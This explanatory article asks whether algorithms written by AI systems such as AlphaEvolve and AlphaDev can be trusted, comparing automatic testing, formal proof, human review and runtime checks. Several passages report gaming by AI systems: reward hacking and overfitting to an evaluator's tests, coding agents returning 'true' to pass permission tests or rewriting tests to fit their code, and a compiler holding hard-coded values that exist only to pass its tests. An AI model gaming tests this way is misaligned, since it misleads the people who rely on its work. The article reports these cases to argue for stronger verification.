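# Whether algorithms written by AI systems can be trusted: testing, proof, human review and checks in use

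## What systems that write algorithms do, and what trusting the result means

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output, such as a way to sort a list or to choose which machine in a data centre should run the next job. A program is an algorithm written in code that a computer can execute. Until recently, almost every algorithm in use was designed by someone who had worked out why it should give the right answer and could explain it to others. AI systems now produce algorithms that nobody designed in detail. Some of these give the best known results on some mathematical problems, and others run in data centres or in the standard libraries that ordinary software calls. Because such code can work before anyone understands it, people who want to rely on it may lack the usual reason for confidence and need other grounds.

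### From automatic programming to AlphaEvolve

In the 1940s, "automatic programming" meant automating the punching of paper tape. Later it meant compilers, the programs that translate readable code into machine instructions. The direct ancestor of today's systems is genetic programming, in which a computer keeps a population of programs, runs and scores each one, and makes new programs by altering and recombining the high scorers. Its weakness was that researchers had to write the rules for altering code by hand, and good rules were hard to design, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues point out in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

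DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a different method for its AlphaTensor system. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) into a single-player game and trained the system to play it by trial and error. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, which did much the same for short sorting routines, with processor instructions as the moves.

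FunSearch, announced in December 2023 (Google DeepMind, 2023), went back to populations of programs but used a large language model to alter them. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025 with the same idea on a larger scale. Open-source versions soon appeared, and one of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

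### The discovery loop

The user gives AlphaEvolve a seed program and an evaluator. The seed program has to run but may be very poor, with functions that just return a constant. The user marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The evaluator is a program that runs each candidate and returns one or more numbers, with higher numbers being better. For example, the kissing number problem is to find how many unit spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. An evaluator for it only needs to check that the proposed spheres touch the central sphere and don't overlap each other, and then count them.

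From there the cycle runs without a person. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, with any background the user supplied, and a language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits to get a child program, which the evaluator runs and scores, and then adds the child and its score to the database. Programs with good scores are more likely to become parents, but the database also keeps dissimilar programs so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. Scoring a candidate can take seconds or about 100 hours of computing, so the user can arrange the tests from easy to hard to eliminate weak candidates early.

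When Novikov and colleagues switched off the repetition and gave the model the same seed program each time, results got clearly worse on both problems they tried. One of their programs for finding faster ways to multiply matrices took 15 successive mutations to reach its final form.

Often the evolving program searches for the answer rather than containing it. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and for most of them had it evolve search procedures. Each procedure gets a fixed time budget, starts from the best object found so far, and receives the score of the best object it finds. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but the search procedure it produces can then try millions of candidates at little expense. However, the procedures themselves become hard to interpret,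 even when the object they find is clear.

FunSearch used the same approach within tighter limits. It evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files, hundreds of lines long, in any programming language. FunSearch used small models and needed on the order of a million samples, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and benefits from stronger models and richer prompts. FunSearch also needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and it optimized one score at a time. For anyone who has to read the result, the difference in length probably matters most, because a person can understand a 15-line function in one sitting but would find several hundred lines of machine-written changes much harder to follow.

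A rising score alone does not show what the loop has found. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems on 16 tasks and classified every edit. The most common type of edit was retuning numerical constants. About 30% of the lines added during a run were exact copies of lines the same run had deleted. They list four ways a score can rise: new algorithmic structure, retuning of an existing method, recombination of ideas the model already had, and overfitting, where a program fits the evaluator's particular tests without getting better at the task. Earning a score through a gap in the evaluator, without doing the intended task at all, is called reward hacking.

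### How a coding agent differs

Most code that AI systems write does not come from such a loop. A coding agent receives a request in ordinary language, such as to fix a fault or add a feature. It reads and edits a software project's files, runs some tests and stops when the change looks finished. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, AlphaEvolve is not suited to this work because it requires working code as input and does not turn plain descriptions into programs.

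Discovery loops and coding agents differ in how their code is checked before it is used. A discovery loop runs thousands of candidates through an evaluator written for that one task, so if the evaluator has a gap, some candidate is likely to exploit it. A coding agent typically proposes one change, and the tests it has to pass may be years old and written for other purposes, or the agent may have written them itself. With coding agents, the more likely problem is that nobody specified what the change had to achieve. Most of the celebrated discoveries come from discovery loops and most of the measured failures from coding agents, so applying a figure for one to the other needs justification.

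### Specifications, oracles, proofs

A specification states precisely what a program must do, but not how. For sorting, it might require that the output contain exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. Both conditions are necessary, since a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the second one. A test oracle decides whether a program's answer to a test input is right. For the input 3, 1, 2, the oracle can be the stored answer 1, 2, 3, or a reference program, which is a slow or simple program that people already accept as correct. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the FunSearch paper by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, uses "specification" to mean the evaluator itself. But a specification in the sense used here covers every possible input, and an evaluator can only run some of them.

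A heuristic is an algorithm that people judge by how good its answers usually are, because the problem has more than one acceptable answer. For example, one heuristic for packing parcels into few boxes is to put each parcel into the fullest box that still has room for it.

A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification, and a computer can check every step. A short proof might show that a function that doubles a whole number always returns an even number, including for the infinitely many inputs that no test will reach. People write such proofs in proof assistants such as Lean, software whose core program, the kernel, checks the logic of each step (Chen and Jiang, 2026, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*).

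A program's operating conditions are the inputs and circumstances it encounters in use, which may differ from those in its tests. A delivery planner tested only on ordinary weeks will eventually have to handle a public holiday. AlphaDev's sorting code contains a subtler example. One of its improvements saves an instruction by computing the smaller of two values, A and B, where the older code computed the smallest of A, B and C. This is correct only because an earlier step ensures that B is no larger than C. If the fragment is reused without that step, it can give wrong answers.

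### Four kinds of generated algorithm

How much any of this helps depends on what the algorithm is for. Some programs exist only to produce one object, and then only the object needs checking. FunSearch's best-known result, a large cap set, is an example. A cap set is a collection of points, each a string of *n* digits from 0 to 2, with no three on a line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. For *n* = 8, the largest known cap set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. A short program can easily confirm the result on a laptop by checking about 22 million triples of points. The search was unreliable, and only 4 of 140 independent runs found the set, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), but this doesn't affect whether the set is valid.

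Perhaps surprisingly, fast methods for multiplying matrices belong here too, although such a method has to work for endlessly many matrices. Multiplication of *n* × *n* matrices corresponds to one fixed three-dimensional array of zeros and ones, the tensor $T_n$. A method that uses *R* multiplications corresponds to a way of writing that array as a sum of *R* simple terms:

$$T_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)} \otimes v^{(r)} \otimes w^{(r)}$$

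Each term combines three lists of numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*, and stands for a single multiplication. AlphaTensor's game begins with $T_n$ and subtracts one term per move. If the player reaches an array of zeros, the terms add up exactly to $T_n$, and this finite calculation proves that the method is correct for all matrices of that size. Fawzi and colleagues used the game to find a method with 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. AlphaEvolve later led to a method with 48 for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers.

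Sorting is different, because users want the program itself and will run it on their own inputs. It also has an exact specification. AlphaDev's routine for three items has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version, and the evaluator ran it on every unsorted sequence of that length and compared the outputs with the expected ones. Three different numbers can arrive in only six orders, or 13 arrangements if ties are included, so a routine that only compares and moves values can be tested on all of them. A routine for lists of any length has an equally exact specification but too many cases to test them all, so unless somebody proves it correct, it has been checked only on a sample.

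Heuristics are judged by how well they perform, since they have no single right answer. In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must place each in a bin immediately, using as few bins as it can. The rules that FunSearch found tend to put an item in the tightest bin only if it fits almost exactly, and otherwise choose a bin that will still have useful space left. On simulated sets of 100,000 items, one such rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 3.79% for the standard best-fit rule. No single placement in those runs was a mistake. The result is an average over item sizes from a particular distribution, and the advantage may disappear if the sizes change. The one absolute requirement is that no bin overflows. The fixed code around the rule ensures this by passing it only bins that have room, so the worst a bad rule can do is waste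 bins. The scheduling rule that Google's data centres took from AlphaEvolve has the same structure.

Most software has requirements that nobody ever wrote down in full. A company's refund rules, for example, are partly in documents, partly in old code and partly in what its staff know. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* describes discovery loops as suited to code with a measurable goal and unsuited to code whose quality depends on human judgment. Even a measurable goal, such as an accurate forecast, requires someone to decide what counts as a good result. When data scientists at the retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve a 28-day sales forecast, their evaluator weighed the first seven days as well as the whole period and penalized forecasts that were too low, because they wanted the shop to have enough stock.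 *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints needed to steer the system to valid solutions. On ordinary projects, people usually don't spend that long finding such constraints for a coding agent.

### Three questions inside the word "trust"

Someone who says they trust a program may mean that it gave correct answers on the inputs people tried. Test results can show this, provided the test oracle was sound.

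Trusting an algorithm may also mean believing that it is robust, so that it will do as well on inputs nobody has tried. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a construction of Kakeya sets, which are sets of points containing a line in every direction, that would work for infinitely many prime numbers. The evaluator could try only a limited selection of primes, so a good score did not guarantee that the construction would work for the rest. For the three-dimensional case, a second AI system wrote a proof, and a third turned it into a formal proof in Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for the third system to formalize, and the mathematicians checked it by hand. A heuristic that isn't robust performs worse on new inputs. On one programming-contest problem that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, a system raised its score on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on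 the hidden ones, while another system gained 1,606 points on the hidden tests.

Trusting the result may also mean letting the program go into use without a person's approval. That decision depends on whether the program is correct, but also on how much damage an error would do, how easily it could be undone, and who would be responsible for it. Companies release programs with known faults every day, and might reasonably hold back one that had been proven to meet its specification if they doubted that the specification described what they wanted. At JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers and uses AlphaEvolve to speed them up, people still make this decision, according to the director of engineering, Dmitrii Batkovich: "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." The decision matters more when a system's output is used in the system itself, as when AlphaEvolve sped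 up the training of the language models it runs on.

There are four competing views on what would justify relying on generated code. The first is that automatic testing is enough if the tests are thorough and include cases that the search never saw. The second is that only a mathematical proof is enough, because any set of tests leaves some inputs untried. The third is that a person must understand the code and take responsibility for it, whatever the tests and proofs show. The fourth is that untrusted code can run as long as a simpler program checks each answer and a fallback (an older or plainer program) is ready to take over when a check fails.

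## The view that automatic testing is enough

On the first view, a program can be trusted because it has passed a check, regardless of who or what wrote it, since a sound evaluator rejects wrong programs from any source. Novikov and colleagues made this case when they announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025: language models supply the ideas, and automated evaluators verify the answers. They accept that the models' suggestions are often wrong, but argue that this does little harm because the evaluator runs every proposal and discards the bad ones. The search can therefore continue for thousands of steps without mistakes piling up. They also acknowledge that the method only suits problems where a program can grade the answer.

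The number of candidate programs is another reason to rely on automatic checks. When the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of one of its models, the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Klarna's engineers told Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that it found rewrites "no engineer would have tried". A person could still read the winning program, but experience with good code may not help much in judging one so unusual. Google tells its cloud customers to define the problem, write the scoring function, run the search and deploy the result. These steps don't include human review, although some customers add it.

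Some engineers apply the same reasoning to ordinary software written by coding agents. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, has a team whose rules forbid people from writing or reviewing code. StrongDM describes the result as "what happens when validation replaces code review".

### Checks that cover every input

Automatic testing is enough for some generated algorithms, because a finite check covers every possible input. Matrix multiplication is a good example. Strassen's method for 2 × 2 matrices computes one entry of the answer by adding two products, $a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22})$ and $(a_{11}+a_{12})b_{22}$. Multiplying out the brackets cancels the terms in $a_{11}b_{22}$ and leaves $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$, which matches the definition of matrix multiplication. This holds whatever numbers the letters stand for, so we can check the method without trying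 particular numbers.

The same comparison works for AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications. Number the 16 entries of each matrix, so that the inputs are $a_1$ to $a_{16}$ and $b_1$ to $b_{16}$, and the entries of the answer are $c_1$ to $c_{16}$. The scheme computes 48 products and then combines them:

$$m_r = \Big(\sum_i u_i^{(r)} a_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_j^{(r)} b_j\Big), \qquad c_k = \sum_{r=1}^{48} w_k^{(r)} m_r$$

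Multiplying out shows that the coefficient of $a_i b_j$ in the formula for $c_k$ is

$$\sum_{r=1}^{48} u_i^{(r)} v_j^{(r)} w_k^{(r)}$$

The coefficient must be 1 if $a_i b_j$ is one of the four products that make up the true $c_k$, and 0 otherwise. With 16 choices each for *i*, *j* and *k*, there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients to compare. Of these, 64 must be 1 and the rest 0. Mathematicians call these conditions the Brent equations, and *On the local dimensions of solutions of Brent equations* (2023) gives their number for matrices of any size. A laptop can check all 4,096 almost instantly. Finding a scheme is much harder than confirming one. *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019) calls confirming a scheme "an easy and straightforward calculation".

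The comparison has to be exact, or a scheme with a tiny error could pass. AlphaEvolve's search programs work with approximate decimals, so the evaluator rounds every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before judging the scheme. The checking program may also contain mistakes, but it is small enough to check in more than one way. The verifier in *An Exact 56-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for General 3*3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) tests a 3 × 3 scheme's 729 conditions in whole numbers, then again modulo 2 and modulo 3. The extra tests add nothing in theory, but they help to catch slips such as a wrong sign.

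Other people can also repeat the check and build on the result. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, transformed AlphaEvolve's scheme, which needed complex numbers, into one that needs only fractions. They also note that someone had announced a similar result earlier. The 4,096 comparisons can't show whether a scheme is new, how fast it is, or how much rounding error it builds up on a real computer. Schemes that pass every comparison can differ in rounding error, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) offers a more accurate one.

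AlphaDev's short sorting routines can be checked completely for a different reason. Only the relative order of the items matters, so 3, 1, 2 and 30, 10, 20 count as one case. There are 13 cases for three items, 75 for four and 541 for five, and Mankowitz and colleagues ran candidate routines on all of them.

For eight items the number of tests rises to 545,835, so the team looked for a shortcut. A sorting network is a fixed list of pairs of positions to compare, and to swap if they are out of order. By the zero-one principle, an old theorem, a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts everything, which would reduce the eight-item check to about 256 tests. But AlphaDev's programs use instructions that are more flexible than swaps, and the team found a 26-instruction program that sorts every four-item sequence of zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. To use the shorter check,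 they had to prove a new theorem with restrictions on when a program may move a value. Passing a finite set of tests proves a program correct only if someone can show that the set is sufficient.

The code that went into use also differed slightly from the code that the evaluator had tested. Mankowitz and colleagues translated the routines for three, four and five items from processor instructions into C++ and submitted them for review, and they became part of LLVM's standard C++ library, which millions of people use. Sorting five items became up to 70% faster, and sorting more than 250,000 became about 1.7% faster. But in the team's own measurements on one Intel processor, most longer lists of decimal numbers were slightly slower to sort than before.

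### When there are too many inputs to try

The same researchers used AlphaDev on a decoder for VarInt, a format that stores small numbers in fewer bytes. The first digit of each byte shows whether another byte follows, and the other seven hold binary digits of the number, starting with the lowest seven. The number 300 becomes 10101100 00000010. To read it, a decoder drops the first digit of each byte and swaps the two groups of seven, which gives 100101100, or 300 in binary. AlphaDev's decoder was about three times as fast as the human version, but the evaluator ran it on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses, while five bytes can take about a trillion values. Testers have several methods for code with too many possible inputs to try them all, and most of these methods work on a decoder like this one.

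**Property-based testing** starts with a rule that every answer must satisfy. A tool then generates thousands of random inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. For VarInt, the rule might be that encoding a number and then decoding it returns the original number. This test can miss an error that the encoder and decoder share. For example, if both use the same wrong order for the groups, decoding still returns the original number.

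Google has used a test of this type on generated code for fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator encrypts random inputs, runs the candidate code on them, decrypts the result and compares it with the expected answer. For a second encryption scheme, it uses a hidden set of inputs with known outputs. AlphaEvolve cut the time for one central operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. A programmer still reviews the best program before it goes into the library. The team would like to replace this review with an automatic check that the old and new code are equivalent, but describes that as an unsolved research problem.

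**Fuzzing** runs a program on random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes, endless loops or forbidden memory access. The tester doesn't need to know the right output. A fuzzer would soon send the VarInt decoder a message in which every byte indicates that another one follows. A decoder that doesn't check for the end of the message would then read past it into whatever data came next. However, fuzzing of this kind cannot detect a decoder that returns the wrong number without any of these failures.

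In a **comparison with a reference program**, the tester runs an existing program, such as an old decoder, and its replacement on the same millions of inputs and investigates any difference. This works well for generated algorithms because most of them replace something that already exists. However, the two programs may share a fault, which the comparison would miss. Calculations with decimals also rarely agree to the last digit, so someone has to decide how large a difference to accept.

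**Metamorphic testing** is for problems where no test oracle exists. The tester may not know the right answer to any single question, but may know how the answers to two questions should be related. Suppose a program is meant to find the fastest route across a city. Closing a road can never make the fastest route faster. If the program finds a 40-minute route with every road open and a 35-minute route with one road closed, the tester can tell, without knowing the fastest route, that the first answer was wrong.

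Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. One planted fault might stop the VarInt decoder from reversing the order of the groups, so that it reads 300 as 5,634. The decoder would still read numbers below 128 correctly, because they fit in one byte. If all the test inputs were that small, the faulty decoder would pass, and the tester would know to add larger ones.

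### How Google checked AlphaEvolve's code

Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. When a machine runs out of memory but still has idle processors, it can't accept more jobs, and the idle capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve produced a rule to reduce this waste. If a job would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

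$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg prefers machines with higher scores. The two ratios add up to least when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use processors and memory evenly. A machine that would give up half of each scores −3, while one that would give up 80% of its processors and 20% of its memory scores −5.25.

Like FunSearch's packing rule, this one only ranks options that the surrounding code has already found suitable, so it cannot send a job to a machine that can't run it. Tests therefore only had to show how much capacity it would save. Novikov and colleagues developed it in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested it on more recent workloads that the search had not seen. After Google installed it on all its machines, measurements confirmed the simulator's results and showed that it recovers 0.7% of the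 company's computing capacity on average. These measurements are the best evidence for the rule because they come from actual use. *LAVA* (2024), which describes another of Google's scheduling algorithms, reports that Borg's releases usually begin with a canary deployment, in which new software first runs on a small part of the system.

AlphaEvolve wrote a second rule, which helps to train Google's Gemini language models. It chooses the tile size for a kernel (a small program tuned for a particular chip) that multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. Tile size affects how long the multiplication takes but not the mathematical operation, so a bad rule would only make the kernel slow. The team collected matrix sizes from people who used the kernel, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half to test the result. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's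 training time by 1%.

A mistake in a chip is harder to correct, because engineers can't easily change a circuit after manufacture. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's AI chip. The new circuit had to pass what Novikov and colleagues call "robust verification methods", and the chip's designers also confirmed that it was correct. Other design software later found the same change independently, which is further evidence that the change was sound but also suggests that Google would have made it anyway.

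AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-generated code for attention, the central calculation in most language models, and made the main part 32% faster. A mistake in this code could have produced wrong answers. The evaluator compared every edited version with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

So Google did not rely on tests alone in any of these four cases. The scheduling and tiling rules could waste resources but could not produce a wrong result, and specialists examined the circuit and the attention code. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported gains from further uses, including another TPU circuit and a change that reduced unnecessary writing to storage in the Spanner database by 20%. They did not describe the checks.

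### Release on withheld scenarios

StrongDM relies on tests much more completely. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), its co-founder Justin McCarthy says a team of three began in July 2025 by deciding not to write any code by hand. They made little progress until they added tests, but then the agents began to take shortcuts. For example, a function that should decide whether a user has permission can pass a narrow test by always returning "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code if the test was stored in the same project.

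The team replaced these tests with scenarios, each describing a user's task from beginning to end, and often kept them outside the project. In one scenario, a new employee in the finance department might ask for access to the payroll file, receive it, and lose it after moving to another department. A language model judges what happened, and the team calculates "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of services the software has to work with, such as Slack and Google Drive. With these, it can do thousands of runs an hour and test how the software handles failures that would be too dangerous to cause on the real services.

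The programmer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares the withheld scenarios to an outside team of testers, which is expensive but very effective. Willison also writes that security software is the last thing one would expect people to build from unreviewed code. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or about $20,000 a month, and Willison finds the method far less interesting at that price. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the question of who answers for software that nobody has reviewed.

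McCarthy shows that a team can work this way but gives no figures for faults found after release, so it is hard to say how reliable the software is. An average satisfaction score also seems a poor way to judge access control. A score of 97% might be fine for an assistant that drafts messages, but if a stranger opens the payroll file in even one of the 30 bad runs, that run matters more than the average.

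### What the view has to assume

Unless a check covers every input, the tests have to resemble the operating conditions, because even a long series of passes may be weak evidence about inputs unlike those tested. One of AlphaEvolve's improvements to the encryption code removed a conversion step, which was safe because the values at that point lie between 0 and 255 and the existing number format can hold them exactly. If a later version of the software allowed larger values, the same code might round them without warning. The published Borg rule has a similar limit, since it divides by zero if a job requests no memory. A simulator that replays past workloads would reveal this problem only if those workloads included such a job.

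StrongDM's imitation services have to resemble the real ones too. According to Willison, agents built them largely from public documentation, and their creator, Jay Taylor, tried to make them fully compatible with widely used software libraries for each service. A real service may still behave in ways that neither the documentation nor the libraries reveal. The people who write an evaluator may also not know at first everything it should test. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* observes that many details of an experiment become clear only after it has begun.

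The view also assumes that the search does not exploit the tests. A human programmer's mistakes usually have nothing to do with the gaps in a set of tests, so a reasonable sample of inputs has a fair chance of catching them. In a discovery loop, however, some candidate is likely to exploit any gap. Withholding some tests helps, as long as their results don't guide the search. StrongDM says its agents keep revising their code until it passes validation. If the agents learn which attempts failed, they gain some information about the scenarios without reading them, and the scenarios gradually become less independent as a test. A second set of scenarios, used only once just before release, would avoid this problem.

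## The view that only a mathematical proof is enough

Even a fresh set of tests tries only some of a program's possible inputs. People who hold the second view therefore think that tests should not be relied on at all, and that generated code should come with a formal proof, which covers every input. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, writes that testing gives a hard-to-measure amount of confidence, while proof gives a guarantee. De Moura created Lean and so is hardly neutral, but the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann reaches much the same conclusion. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, writes that he would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and that he would then choose that code over handwritten code.

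If the tests are a fixed list of a thousand inputs with their right answers, a program could pass by storing those answers and returning zero for every other input. Such a program exists for any fixed list that leaves some inputs out, and a search that rewards only passing would not penalize it. De Moura gives the example of a 100,000-line compiler that the AI company Anthropic had a team of coding agents write in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile the Linux operating system, but according to de Moura it also contains fixed values whose only purpose is to satisfy its tests.

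Fresh random inputs would defeat this trick, and de Moura accepts that property-based testing would probably have caught it in the compiler. Random inputs are much less likely to catch rare faults. If a program takes a 64-bit number and gives a wrong answer for one of the 18 billion billion possible values, a million random tests have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding it. An accidental fault that rare would hardly matter, but an attacker who planted it would know which value to send.

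Some faults don't affect an algorithm's output. Suppose an AI system rewrites a library that encrypts internet traffic, and one step takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others. The library still encrypts every message correctly, but an attacker who times enough replies may be able to work out the key. Ordinary tests would miss this because they check only the output. An attempt to prove that the timing doesn't depend on the key would fail and expose the faulty step, if the specification included this requirement.

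Engineers have known these arguments for decades but mostly ignored them, because for most companies a proof would cost more than the bugs it prevented. Researchers proved the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system core that had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Kleppmann says the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about half a day's work for each line of code. He expects AI to change this because language models are becoming good at writing proofs, and their mistakes do little harm when a checker rejects bad proofs and the model tries again. The proof's author can be careless or even dishonest, since the checker tests only the proof. Novikov and colleagues made the same argument about AlphaEvolve's evaluators, but an evaluator usually tests a program on only a sample of inputs.

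### From a specification to a checked proof

The work starts with a specification. For a program that takes a list *x* and returns a sorted list *y*, it has two clauses:

$$y_i \le y_j \ \text{ whenever } i<j \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{count}(v,y)=\mathrm{count}(v,x)\ \text{ for every value } v$$

The first clause requires the output to be in order. The second requires it to be a rearrangement of the input, with each value occurring as often in *y* as in *x*. The second clause rules out the program that always returns an empty list, but weaker versions of it would still allow other wrong outputs. If the output only has to be as long as the input, the program can turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. If every item in the output must also occur in the input, it can return 1, 1, 1. If every item in the input must occur in the output as well, it can still turn 3, 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 3. Each of these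 programs meets its specification as written, so a checker would accept a correct proof that it does.

The next step is to write the sorting program. Insertion sort, one of the simplest, sets aside the first item, sorts the rest of the list the same way, and then puts the item it set aside just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none.

The proof needs two facts about that last step. Inserting the new item keeps an ordered list in order, because everything in front of the item is smaller and everything behind it is at least as large. The step also adds one item and changes no others. The rest follows by induction. An empty list meets both clauses, and if the program correctly sorts every list of *n* items, it also sorts every list of *n* + 1 items, since it sorts *n* of them and inserts the one left over. This short argument therefore proves that the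 program correctly sorts lists of any length.

An AI system can find a proof by any method, including guesswork. Lean turns the proof into a detailed record of logical steps, which the kernel checks one at a time. If the proof leaves out a case, such as a list with repeated items, the kernel rejects it. The kernel, the compiler and the hardware that runs the program are all part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean anything. De Moura says a kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for people to audit completely. Programmers have also written separate versions of the kernel in other languages, so a fault in one can be detected when its result differs from another's.

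Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, instead has the programmer write the specification and some hints beside the code, while an automatic solver supplies most of the logical steps. This usually takes less effort, but the solver is a large program that users have to trust. De Moura also objects that such proofs often break when the solver is updated.

With either tool, a person can skip the proof and read only the specification. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, compares this to Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof of hundreds of pages. A more extreme example is the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's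 attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. No person could realistically check that by reading, but the Lean version passed several independent computer checks. Miranda warns, however, that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

### A slow program as the specification

Stating exactly what a program should do can be hard, so de Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and using it as the specification for the fast one. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with prime numbers. The slow program tries every number from 1 to *n* as a divisor, and *n* is prime if exactly two of them divide it. The fast program tries only the numbers from 2 up to the square root of *n*. For 1,000,003, which is prime, the slow program needs about a million divisions and the fast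 one needs 999.

The proof connects the two programs with a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program goes round its loop. The invariant is that the program has recorded a divisor exactly when one of the numbers tried so far divides *n*. The verifier breaks the claim into 15 smaller statements and proves 14 of them automatically. A person or an AI prover has to supply the argument for the last one, which is the reason the fast method works. If *n* = *a* × *b*, then *a* and *b* can't both be larger than the square root of *n*, so a number with no divisor between 2 and its square root is prime.

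Testers also compare new programs with slow ones, but only on the inputs they try, while a proof that the two programs are equivalent covers every possible input. Gorantala and colleagues wanted such a check for their encryption code, and an AI agent at the Lean project has started on one for a compression library. An obvious weakness of the method is that if the slow program contains a mistake, the fast one has to reproduce it to pass.

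### Checking every delivery

The idea of checking code without trusting its author is older than language models. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a way for a computer to safely run a program from a stranger. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may read only its own part of memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver works out from the program itself what must be true for it to be safe, then checks that the proof establishes this. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program is still safe. The supplier has to find the proof, while the receiver only has to check it. The proof shows only that the program obeys the safety policy, so the program can still give wrong answers.

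Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998), in *Translation Validation*, applied similar reasoning to compilers. A compiler is large and changes often, so proving that it always translates correctly takes a lot of work, and every new version needs a new proof. They proposed checking each translation instead, with a tool that confirms that the output behaves as the source program does. A faulty compiler is then still usable, as long as the tool rejects the bad translations.

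This reasoning applies even more strongly to language models. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will always write correct code, but it may be feasible to prove that one particular program it has written is correct.

### How often AI systems can write the proofs

DafnyBench (Loughridge et al., 2024) measures a limited part of the work. The model receives a Dafny program and its specification without the hints the verifier needs, and must add hints until the proof succeeds. The best model did this for about 68% of the programs in 2024, and the best single model had reached 89% a year later.

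In vericoding, the model gets only a specification and has to write both the program and the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) found that existing models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Part of the gap probably comes from Dafny's solver, which fills in steps that a Lean proof often has to spell out. The tasks also differed between languages, so the figures give only a rough comparison.

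*SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest of the newer Dafny figures. Its system starts from a description in ordinary English. When the verifier rejects a program, the system sorts the error into one of a few types and asks the model for the matching repair. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, it produced verified programs for 91.6% of 178 tasks, against 85.4% for the best rival method. The model also wrote the specifications in these runs, so the 91.6% counts programs that meet the model's own reading of the task. Liu and colleagues measure agreement with a reference solution separately.

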